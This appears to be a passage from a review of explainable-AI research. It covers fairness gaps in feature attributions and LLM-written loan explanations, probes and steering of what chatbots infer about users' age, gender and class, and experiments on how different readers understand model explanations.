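Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They used six attribution methods to explain five fairly small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Their data included 1,610 pairs of sentences identical except for words such as "he" and "she", 1,675 pairs of stereotyped and reversed sentences, and the COMPAS records of 1,175 women and 4,997 men. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, quality measure and training run, 72.4 percent showed a statistically significant difference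 between male and female texts, and in 54.8 percent the difference was also reasonably large.

Such differences are far too common to be chance. The researchers conclude that the explanation methods cause them, but this is less clear. Their main evidence is that the differences persisted in models they trained from scratch on the matched sentences alone. But a model can learn a lopsided rule from balanced data. The task was to classify a sentence's gender, and a model could do this by answering "female" if it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change its answer, but deleting "he" would not. One quality measure is how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are deleted, so even a perfect explanation would score differently for the two sexes. The researchers also found that, for a given model, most methods tended to favour the same sex on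 measures of faithfulness, which suggests that the differences depend heavily on the model.

### From shares to sentences

Few loan applicants know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, so some developers have a language model turn the numbers into a letter. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, checked whether this step treats groups equally. They trained models on data about credit, employment, school performance and the bar exam. They then picked 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset and had five language models explain the three most important inputs.

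Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether an input had helped or hurt the person 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent for GPT-4.1 and 71.2 percent for GPT-4o mini. Across all five models, most errors presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. In the employment data, for example, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini described it as hurting in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, the model described the effect of the most important input correctly for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

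Van den Bulck and colleagues found a similar gap between younger and older employees, and tested its cause by changing the age in the prompt. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the gap came from other details about the employees, and hiding their age would not have helped. The two most accurate language models showed no such gaps.

Some of these errors may come from mixing two comparisons. The prompts gave the average values for people with favourable predictions, but the SHAP program normally compares a person with the training data. Suppose the loan applicant had six years of history, while the background average was four and the average among accepted applicants was 12. The share would be +1, and a letter saying that her history was too short would count as an error, even though it was shorter than the average for accepted applicants. The researchers did not test how often this happened.

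Accurate letters could still differ by the applicant's race. When the prompt for the bar exam data disclosed race, 38 percent of letters to non-white applicants and 12 percent of letters to white applicants included a statement, added by Claude Sonnet 4.6, that race or gender had played no part. These statements displaced other information because the letters were limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the less important inputs when the prompt disclosed race and 28 percent when it did not.

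A language model that makes the decision itself is harder to check, because no list of correct shares exists. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether such models' explanations are less faithful for some groups. Its measure uses only the visible text, and the paper describes it as a rough proxy for what happens inside the model.

### Models built to be interpretable

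An explanation has no fidelity gap when it is the model itself. The lender's two-weight formula is an example, because anyone can read it without a second program to explain it. Many researchers have assumed that making a large language model readable in this way would make it much worse.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested that assumption at the company Guide Labs. Their model, Steerling-8B, has an extra layer that represents text in terms of more than 33,000 named concepts, plus a remainder for anything they do not cover. The model generates words by adding up the contributions of these parts, so developers can see each concept's exact contribution and strengthen or weaken a concept. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.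 In experiments with models of different sizes, the interpretable design reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with size.

Steerling-8B also addresses a problem with many attribution methods, which remove inputs from a model that has never seen an incomplete case. It learned to handle missing words during training by guessing words hidden at random.

This is good evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance much, but the explanations still depend on assumptions. Guide Labs built the list of concepts by collecting hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merging them, so any distinction lost in the merging has no name in the explanation. ImageNet's users inherited WordNet's categories in much the same way. Even with a readable model, someone still has to choose what to compare a person with. The lender's formula is completely open, but the sign of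 the applicant's share still flipped when the comparison changed.

### Choosing the comparison openly

Defenders of these methods can reply that every explanation needs a comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research that found people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably means "rather than an A−", so Merrick and Taly would compare it with the essays that got an A−, not with the whole class. They want the person asking to choose the comparison.

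Their test on data from Lending Club, an American loan company, shows the benefit of comparing a rejected borrower with accepted applicants. The model had rejected a borrower with a high income. When the explanation compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each received a share of 0.00. When it compared the borrower with accepted applicants, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total difference of about 0.22. Someone who saw only the first explanation would think these three factors had played no part.

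American credit rules already let lenders choose how to identify the main reasons for refusing an applicant. *Comment for 1002.9*, guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes two acceptable methods. A lender may select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who had just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 20 for income. If people who just passed average 30 and 24, the main reason under the first method is credit history. If all applicants average 25 and 29, the main reason under the second is income. The guidance does not require the lender to tell the applicant which method it used.

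The defence succeeds, but only if readers know what the comparison is. Three changes to the design of explanations would help:

- State the comparison. If the pass mark were 8, the lender could write: "You scored 7. People who just passed had eight years of credit history on average, and you had six, which accounts for the missing point."
- Let the reader change it. The applicant could then see that her history was short for the population but long for a recent immigrant. The lender should fix the default in advance so that it can't pick whichever comparison looks best in each case, and should exclude groups so small that an average would reveal someone's details.
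- Report fidelity by group, with the number of people in each. In the earlier example, 65 percent agreement among 100 people has a 95 percent interval of roughly 56 to 74 percent. The report should also give the model's most common answer for each group and how often it occurs, so that readers can recognise trivial agreement.

The letter about the missing point is useful partly because the lender's model is so simple that two more years of history would add exactly one point. In a complex model, an input's share describes a difference from the background and may not show what the applicant could change to get a loan. Many lenders also lack the demographic data needed to report fidelity by group.

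## Interpretability studies of what language models infer about their users

Researchers use the term "user model" for what a language model infers about the person it is talking to. A chatbot usually receives only a conversation, whereas a lender's model receives an applicant's income and credit history as labelled inputs. The chatbot may still give different advice to someone who writes like a teenager or mentions a luxury car. Unlike the assumed user that designers work from, a user model can change with every message and can form without anyone at the company choosing it.

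### How researchers read and change activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the user's gender, from these numbers. To build one, researchers need conversations for which they already know the answer. A training procedure finds a weight for each activation, and the probe then estimates a probability:

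p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights. The term θ · x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and σ turns that sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model had only two activations, 0.5 and 1.5, and the probe's weights for "female" were 1 and −1, the sum would be −1 and the probability about 27 percent.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may make no use of it. Steering is a way to find out. Researchers change the activations while the model writes and see whether the answer changes. They usually add a multiple of a fixed direction:

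x′ = x + N · v

The direction v is often the probe's own list of weights, and N sets the strength. In the example, adding the weights once gives activations of 1.5 and 0.5, which raises the probability of "female" to 73 percent. If the chatbot now recommends a different outfit, the direction affects its answers.

### Probes for age, gender, education and class

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied both techniques to Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The researchers could not find real conversations labelled with users' details, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. GPT-4 agreed with the intended label 88 to 95 percent of the time for age, gender and socioeconomic status, but it could not judge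 education reliably. The researchers dropped a planned non-binary category because, among other problems, the generated data confused non-binary gender with sexual orientation.

The researchers added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and trained probes on the activations at its last word. These "reading probes" correctly classified 94 to 98 percent of held-out test conversations. A second set, the "control probes", used the activations at the end of the user's last message and was correct for 91 to 96 percent.

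For the steering test, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards each of two contrasting groups and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups. GPT-4 was right for 93 to 100 percent of the questions when they steered with the control probes and 80 to 93 percent with the reading probes, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing.

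Steering could change the factual content of the chatbot's answers as well as their tone. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights were available.

### A dashboard for users

Chen and colleagues then built the probes into a chat window called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation showed the most likely group for each attribute, with a percentage, and updated as the user typed more. Users could also set an attribute themselves, for instance by changing gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again.

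Nineteen people asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the display for another, and the display with its controls for the third. After six turns, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

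Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, mostly by changing a setting and comparing the results. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three people got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who got better answers this way said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

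Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them. One disliked the thought of an AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen". Seven worried about privacy, and some of them expected companies to use the information for targeted advertising. Wrong guesses could also be hurtful, as could having to correct them. One participant pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to select "low". Participants still rated their wish to see the user model at an average of 6.11 out of 7.

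The 19 users were unusual in that all had a degree, nine of them a doctorate, and most came from science or technology. The researchers did not ask about socioeconomic status, so the study can't show whether that part of the display was accurate or how poorer users would feel about it. The biased answers are worth following up, but they are not measurements of bias. A steered answer can differ from the original simply because steering disturbs the activations. Finding out how much of the difference is due to gender or class would take many repetitions, including some with a random direction of the same size.

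### What the wording gives away

In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) called the probes into question. Garg trained a classifier on the same role-played conversations, using counts of short sequences of words and letters instead of a language model. The table compares its accuracy with the results from Chen and colleagues.

| | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Steering with reading probe | Steering with control probe |
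|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Every reading probe was within the margin of error of the wording-only score, and every control probe was below it. The classifier scored about as well, 91 to 98 percent, when it saw only the users' messages, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote. Some of these clues were only quirks of the program that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy for gender fell to 76 percent.

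Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the text. But the probes read the activations at a single position, and information from earlier words has to pass through the layers to reach that position. Accuracy could therefore rise even if the model were only collecting telltale words.

The high probe scores thus cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, though Garg acknowledges that they cannot rule one out either. The role-playing programs had instructions to make each user's attribute show, so a word counter was almost certain to score well. For age, a probe could beat the word counter by at most two percentage points, however rich the model's picture of the user was. A model can also make a real inference from obvious evidence, just as a doctor who recognises measles from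 the rash has made a diagnosis even if a checklist would have given the same result.

A better test would train a probe on one kind of clue and try it on another. Garg describes an example from research on whether language models represent truth. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger could tell correct Spanish–English translations from incorrect ones with 97 percent accuracy. A classifier trained only on the wording of the same statements scored 49 percent, no better than chance, because the words that gave away the answer in one dataset didn't help in the other.

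### Whether steering answers the challenge

Steering is better evidence than accuracy that the model uses the information the probes found. If the probes had found only traces of vocabulary that the model ignores, pushing the activations in those directions should not have produced answers that GPT-4 could match to the right group so reliably. The control probes steered best, although all of them were less accurate than the word counter. A direction can therefore strongly affect a model's answers even when it gives a researcher no information beyond what is in the text.

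This is only a partial answer. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce different answers, and they set the strength of the intervention by trying it on a few other questions. They showed that they could make the model answer as though it were addressing a woman, but not that it does so without the intervention whenever a woman writes. The "female" direction might also only make words such as "dress" more likely, without representing anything about the person asking. To settle this, researchers would have to remove the information about the user's gender from the model and check whether its ordinary answers stop differing between users.

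The user study offers tentative evidence that the probes track something the model uses. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man who had not mentioned his gender, and the display showed that it had classified him as female. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern several times, with the display often matching the chatbot's answers even when it was wrong about the user. However, the display and the answers could both have been responding to the same words.

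### Stereotypes and stated identities

Another weakness of the role-played conversations is that a program told to write as a male user may have him talk about stereotypically male interests, so researchers cannot separate a user's gender from stereotypes about it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, dealt with this by writing the users' lines from templates. They studied implicit personalisation, in which a model adapts its answers to characteristics it has inferred from indirect clues.

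The researchers ran 14,000 conversations with three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no details. In six further rounds, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These topics were neutral in some conversations and stereotypical of a group in others. In the hardest cases, the topics clashed with the introduction, as when a man discussed clothing design.

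The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" option. The probe for race therefore learned from statements such as "I am Asian", and its training data did not mention interests such as miso soup. When users gave no demographic details but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero.

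This partly answers Garg's objection, because a word counter trained on the introductions would have had no basis for connecting miso soup with being Asian. The models' replies might have helped it, though, since they were part of the conversation and could have mentioned Asian food. A wording-only comparison on these conversations would show how much that matters. During neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards classifying users as children, and Gemma's became more random for other attributes.

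When a user who had given no details asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2 percent of the time. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the inference. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival of "my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

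Stating one's identity reduced these assumptions but did not always prevent them. When the topics were stereotypically linked to a gender other than the one the user had stated, the probe for Llama misclassified the user's gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the pair of genders.

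Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to steer the models. Steering towards the user's stated group worked well. By the end of the conversation, that group was the models' most likely completion of "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent, in more than 77 percent of cases. Steering towards "no information" did not work, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This was the closest the study came to removing the information. Its failure is a reason for caution about what the probe's directions represent, because a direction that distinguishes introductions with no personal details may not stop a model from guessing when it is used for steering.

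### Decoders and circuits

Chen and colleagues labelled each conversation with the identity of an imaginary user. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, published in November 2025, Choi and others at Transluce, a research organisation, instead labelled conversations by what the model assumed about the user. Huang, Choi and colleagues explain in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) that the model answered several questions for each conversation, and the dataset kept only conversations where its answers consistently fitted the same assumption. The data covered 80 attributes, including employment and marital status.

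Huang and colleagues used this dataset to train a tool that answers questions about another model's activations. It works in two steps:

1. An encoder reads the activations for each word of the user's message and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts it has learned.
2. A decoder, which is an adapted copy of the model under study, receives these concepts and a question, such as whether the assistant is assuming a particular gender.

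The encoder isn't given the question, so it has to learn concepts that are useful for many questions. The researchers trained the decoder on 78 of the attributes and tested it on gender and age. With enough training data, it did about as well as a decoder that received all the activations. This suggests that researchers could use one tool to look for assumptions that nobody had thought to build a probe for.

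In one of their examples, a hidden instruction states that the user is a woman, and she then asks about brain fog. Her message does not mention gender, and the decoder receives activations only from the message, so a word counter given the same message could not detect her gender. The example shows that the model still represents a fact it was given when it processes her question, but not whether it would have guessed her gender from subtler clues. The concepts can also be hard to interpret. In an example with a male user, the relevant ones included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

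Circuit tracing estimates how much each part of a model contributed to a particular output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small case study of users' gender. An imaginary user mentioned something such as lifting weights at the gym, then asked for a Wikipedia-style summary box about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the word "gender", and traced which neurons (the model's individual computing units) contributed to the next word.

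One neuron's contribution perfectly separated the male examples from the rest. One of the best indicators of non-binary users was a neuron whose automatically generated description mentions LGBTQ+ identities, which resembles the confusion in Chen and colleagues' generated data. Arora and colleagues call their dataset "relatively contrived", and it required the model to name a gender. They do not report steering these neurons.

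They also found that the model's inferences did not appear at any fixed position in the text, which is a problem for a dashboard that has to read them from a specific position. The unfinished sentence that Chen and colleagues added avoids this problem by concentrating the information in one place, but it may also prompt the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made.

### Whether to show people the inferences

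Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) mapped the existing interfaces to models' internals in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* and found that most serve expert auditors rather than ordinary users. Yet users have the most direct interest in contesting a wrong inference about themselves, and they know the right answer. Since chatbots rarely state their assumptions when asked, a display of these inferences may be the only way for users to discover them.

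But assumptions are also built into the display. TalkTuner offered two genders and three levels of socioeconomic status, and it put everyone aged 18 to 64 in a single group. The researchers chose these categories, and a probe can only assign users to the groups it was trained on. The model might treat a nurse differently from a banker without representing anything like "middle" status, but the panel would still show a level. The male and female probes were separate, so both could in principle give a low score, though the display would still have no label for a non-binary user. Several participants asked for finer categories, including non-binary gender and ethnicity. Adding them would let more people recognise themselves, and the system would also be guessing at more sensitive facts.

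A chatbot's guess about a user is hard to read while it is spread across thousands of activations. Once a dashboard displays it as "socioeconomic status: low, 85 percent", a colleague can see it over the user's shoulder and the company can store it. Users who correct a mistake may give the company accurate information it did not have. But one participant said that without the dashboard, people would not know how much the chatbot had inferred.

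An AI agent's behavior can also reveal inferences about its user that never appear on screen. Many agents now retain information about their users from one task to the next. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this information a "user model", however the system stores it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, they tested whether an outsider who deals with the agent, such as a service provider, could work out what the user model contains from the agent's choices. For example, if an agent picks vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering when nobody has mentioned diet, the outsider can infer that the user is probably vegetarian.

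Their method scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding true facts and penalises false ones, while the best earlier method scored 0.10. On three commercial memory services it scored 0.50 against 0.18, though with only 20 facts per service, all about invented people. Stronger defences reduced the leak but made the agents less useful. A business that deals with someone's agent could therefore learn things from the profile that that person has never seen.

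The evidence from Neplenbroek and colleagues suggests that steering cannot yet provide the most attractive control, a button that stops the chatbot from making assumptions about the user. A button that only appeared to work would be worse than none. A more promising design would let users compare what the chatbot tells different kinds of people, which is how participants in the dashboard study found most of the biased answers. On request, the chatbot could answer the same travel question as it would for a richer and a poorer customer, without first displaying a guess about which one the user is. Somebody would still have to choose the groups, but the user would not have to belong to any of them.

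## Experiments with people who read explanations

What a chatbot infers about its user can affect its answers, and designers also make assumptions about who will read an explanation. Sunny (2025), in *Trust in Transparency*, repeats a common complaint that researchers design most explanation methods for other researchers rather than for the people a system affects. The founders of Amsterdam's Digital City made a similar mistake when they treated themselves as typical users. If the complaint is right, people with technical training should understand these explanations and other readers should struggle. Experiments support only part of this, because trained readers often struggle too.

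### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested two tools that data scientists use to inspect models. One was SHAP, the feature attribution method based on Shapley values. The other was a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so plotting a curve shows exactly how that input affects the score.

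The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of these tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The data came from the 1994 American census, and the exercise contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, the researchers had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as a programmer might when filling in missing ages with the average, so the charts showed a strange spike at 38.

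On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Most realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and that a few individual explanations were a poor guide to improving it. The other four problems were flaws in how the data had been prepared, and participants caught them only 11 times out of a possible 44. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

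Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with labels rearranged to make the least important inputs look the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, but the researchers found no difference in how reasonable the two groups thought the explanations were or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. Fewer than 6 percent could accurately say what the score on any of the charts meant.

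Everyone in the first exercise used a tool, so it cannot show that the tools made people miss errors they would otherwise have caught. But it is good evidence that people with technical training can still misread an explanation. The tool's design also mattered, since people who used the GAM read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP read theirs. More experienced respondents were more sceptical of the explanations. Kaur and colleagues call this correlation strong, but at −0.17 it accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation.

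### When people can see the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a simpler model is easier for everyone to check. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

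In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then made their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured two distances:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

A low simulation error suggests the person understands how the model works, and a low deviation means they follow its predictions. For ordinary apartments, following them was sensible because the model was more accurate than the participants. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed them no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its formula hidden.

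The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People should have deviated from the model's price, but those who could see the formula deviated less than those who could not. The second experiment, which used lower prices, had the same result. The results were less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People deviated by similar amounts whether or not they saw the formula, although those who saw it made worse estimates.

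The third experiment asked people for a price before they knew about the model, then let them revise it. This allowed the researchers to calculate the "weight of advice":

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after the model predicts $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. By this measure, the simple visible model influenced people no more than the complex hidden one. However, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

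Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. This explanation fits the results, and it means a short warning about the specific case may be more useful than a full account of the model. But these experiments tested only one kind of mistake. A visible formula should be more useful when it contains something plainly objectionable, such as a penalty for being a woman.

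### Different reasons for trusting the same numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared students taking AI courses with online workers who had no background in AI. Participants watched imaginary robots fetch supplies for stranded space explorers. One robot gave reasons in everyday English, another only announced its actions, and a third showed the numbers it used to rank its possible moves.

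Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified. People with an AI background tended to assume they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's behaviour, even when they did not fully understand them, while people without one tended to treat numbers they could not understand as a sign of intelligence. Both groups also used the explanations in ways the designers had not intended.

Asking people how much they trusted the robot would not have revealed this difference, which matters for design. A note on what the numbers leave out might help the first group, while the second may need plain words instead of numbers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI training, because students and paid online workers also differ in other ways.

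### Describing readers without job titles

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Harini Suresh and colleagues, 2021) offers a more precise way to describe readers than "expert" or "patient". Its framework separates what people know from what they need. Knowledge can come from study (formal), practice (instrumental) or lived experience (personal). It can also be about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting in which people use the system. The table gives invented examples for a program that predicts diabetes.

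| | Machine learning | Diabetes | The local clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Knows what a Shapley value is | Has studied how insulin works | Knows the law on patients' rights |
| Instrumental | Has used software that gives risk scores | Measures blood sugar every day | Knows how to get a second opinion |
| Personal | Has received a wrong automated decision | Has lived with the disease for 20 years | Knows which neighbours cannot travel to appointments |

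The framework divides needs into broad goals and the smaller tasks that serve them. A patient whose goal is to challenge a prediction might first have to find out which test results the program used. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the same prediction might need to know how often the program is wrong for similar patients.

This helps to explain Kaur's results. The 11 data scientists in her study knew about machine learning, but on average they rated their familiarity with the census data at only 2 out of 7. A job title is also a poor guide to what someone wants. A data scientist who has been refused a loan has much the same goal as any other applicant, and could use the same explanation if it avoided unfamiliar terms.

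The framework helps designers ask better questions, but it doesn't show that matching explanations to readers works. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) gives a reason to be cautious about such matching. In its experiment, 149 people used a system that flagged inappropriate comments. Of the personal characteristics measured, only age and openness, a personality trait, affected how well people understood the system. An experiment of this size could miss modest effects. Everyone also used the same system, so the result doesn't rule out adapting explanations to different tasks.

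### Who takes part in the experiments

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Uwe Peters and Mary Carman reviewed more than 200 studies in which people used AI explanations. Most did not consider cultural differences and sampled only Western populations, yet drew conclusions about people in general. Peters and Carman cite psychological research which found that people in many Western countries tend to explain behaviour by a person's own beliefs and desires, while people in some other countries more often refer to social norms or circumstances. An explanation that lists only an applicant's own characteristics may therefore seem more complete to some readers than to others.

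The review shows a gap in the evidence but does not establish that any particular explanation fails outside the West. The experiments described here do little to fill that gap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's first experiment recruited only people in the United States, and Kaur found her respondents through social media and mailing lists at one technology company. The more recent *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) accepted people from any country if they were fluent in English, but it did not compare cultures. To make that comparison, researchers would have to give similar groups in several countries the same task in their own languages.

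Online samples can be unusual in other ways. Truss and his co-authors wanted to study readers without specialist knowledge, so they excluded people with doctorates, but 89 percent of their 128 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 59 percent said they used tools for explaining AI at least once a week. Either the group was exceptionally experienced, or many of them understood the question differently from the researchers. Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, though the researchers also report conclusive results for this group.

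### The same added text for everyone

Truss and his co-authors tested whether plain-language explanations make charts easier to understand. Participants saw seven charts, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards, both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. All participants received the same explanation for a given chart.

On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of such charts gained the most. This supports part of the complaint that researchers write for one another, since the charts alone suited experienced readers better. It also shows that designers can help newcomers without writing a separate version for them.

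These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the experiment did not test whether they could use the charts better. In the first apartment experiment, which also used a five-point scale, people rated their confidence in the simple visible model 0.25 points higher than in the complex hidden one, but they followed it no more closely.

The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol not only to translate the charts but also to mention improvements in accuracy where it could. For the circuit board, the added text stated that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. A favourable statistic like this could increase trust even if readers learned nothing about how the model worked.

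Truss and colleagues estimate that the gain in perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 points of the gain in trust. They acknowledge that they did not vary understanding independently. Someone who liked the text might have rated both understanding and trust higher, so the estimate is weak evidence that understanding caused the trust.

Readers can also learn by trying a system themselves. Sunny interviewed seven people, recruited from the researcher's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends, while they used a simulated loan program. One found that it accepted an income of 30,000 and rejected 25,000. Another could tell from an explanation that income mattered more than sex, but not by how much. A third asked whether they could put questions to the system. Interviews with seven acquaintances cannot show which kind of explanation works best, but designers need to know very little about people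 to let them change an input and see the result.

### Different versions for different readers

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, went further and built a system that writes separate explanations for clinicians, patients and data scientists. The system, XstrAI, explains predictions of diabetes and stroke in four steps:

1. It stores the prediction and each input's SHAP value in a fixed record, which is the same for all three readers.
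2. One language model plans an explanation for a particular reader.
3. A second model writes it.
4. A third model checks the text against the record and can send it back for revision up to twice.

The last step can catch serious errors. In one stroke case, the draft for the patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, but both had made that prediction less likely. The checking model sent the draft back.

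Only AI models compared XstrAI with other systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each ranked 14 explanations of every case for each type of reader. XstrAI's explanations for clinicians and patients ranked first, and those for data scientists ranked third, behind two simple prompts that specified who the reader was. The three models' rankings were largely similar for the patient texts but differed widely for the clinician texts, where XstrAI had its biggest lead over the runner-up.

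Fifteen people also rated XstrAI's explanations, five for each type of reader. The "patients" were members of the public without medical or technical backgrounds. They gave the texts 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable, but 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. Everyone read only the version for their own group and saw nothing from a competing system, so the ratings cannot show whether adapting the text to each group helped.

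The patient version also matched the record less closely. A language model read the finished texts and scored their agreement, and a score of 1 in the table means perfect agreement.

| | Clinician | Data scientist | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each input raised or lowered the risk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Order of importance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Some of the lower scores may reflect vague wording rather than outright mistakes. But simple language doesn't have to be this vague. When the researchers told a model only to write for a patient, its texts scored 0.99 for direction.

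The change in order was deliberate. XstrAI's patient version moved inputs a person could change, such as weight, up by an average of 0.62 places. Suppose age added 20 percentage points to someone's predicted risk, blood sugar added 10 and weight added 5. A patient who read about weight first could easily think it was the main reason for the prediction. Putting weight first is reasonable for someone who wants to know what they can do, as long as the text explains the order and does not present the SHAP value as the benefit of losing weight.

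Some patients may need more basic information first. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa that can act without a clinician checking each result. One system in Tanzania reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can work where no trained reader is present. Brown and Yamoah propose telling patients, in their own language, that a computer analysed their data, what it found and why, and that they can ask for a person to review the result. A health worker could say this aloud to help people who cannot read a long consent form.

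Brown and Yamoah describe their principles as hypotheses and have no data from patients, so trials would have to establish which wording people understand. The right to a human review may also be hard to honor where it is needed most, since clinics often use the software because they lack specialists.

### One record with several views

Adapting explanations has drawbacks even when every version is accurate. Somebody has to decide which version each person gets, and software that infers a reader's education or background can be wrong, as the chatbot dashboard was. A patient who receives only the simple version may not know what the doctor was told, and so may be unable to question it. A single account avoids these problems, but if it contains everything a data scientist needs, many patients will struggle to find the part that matters to them.

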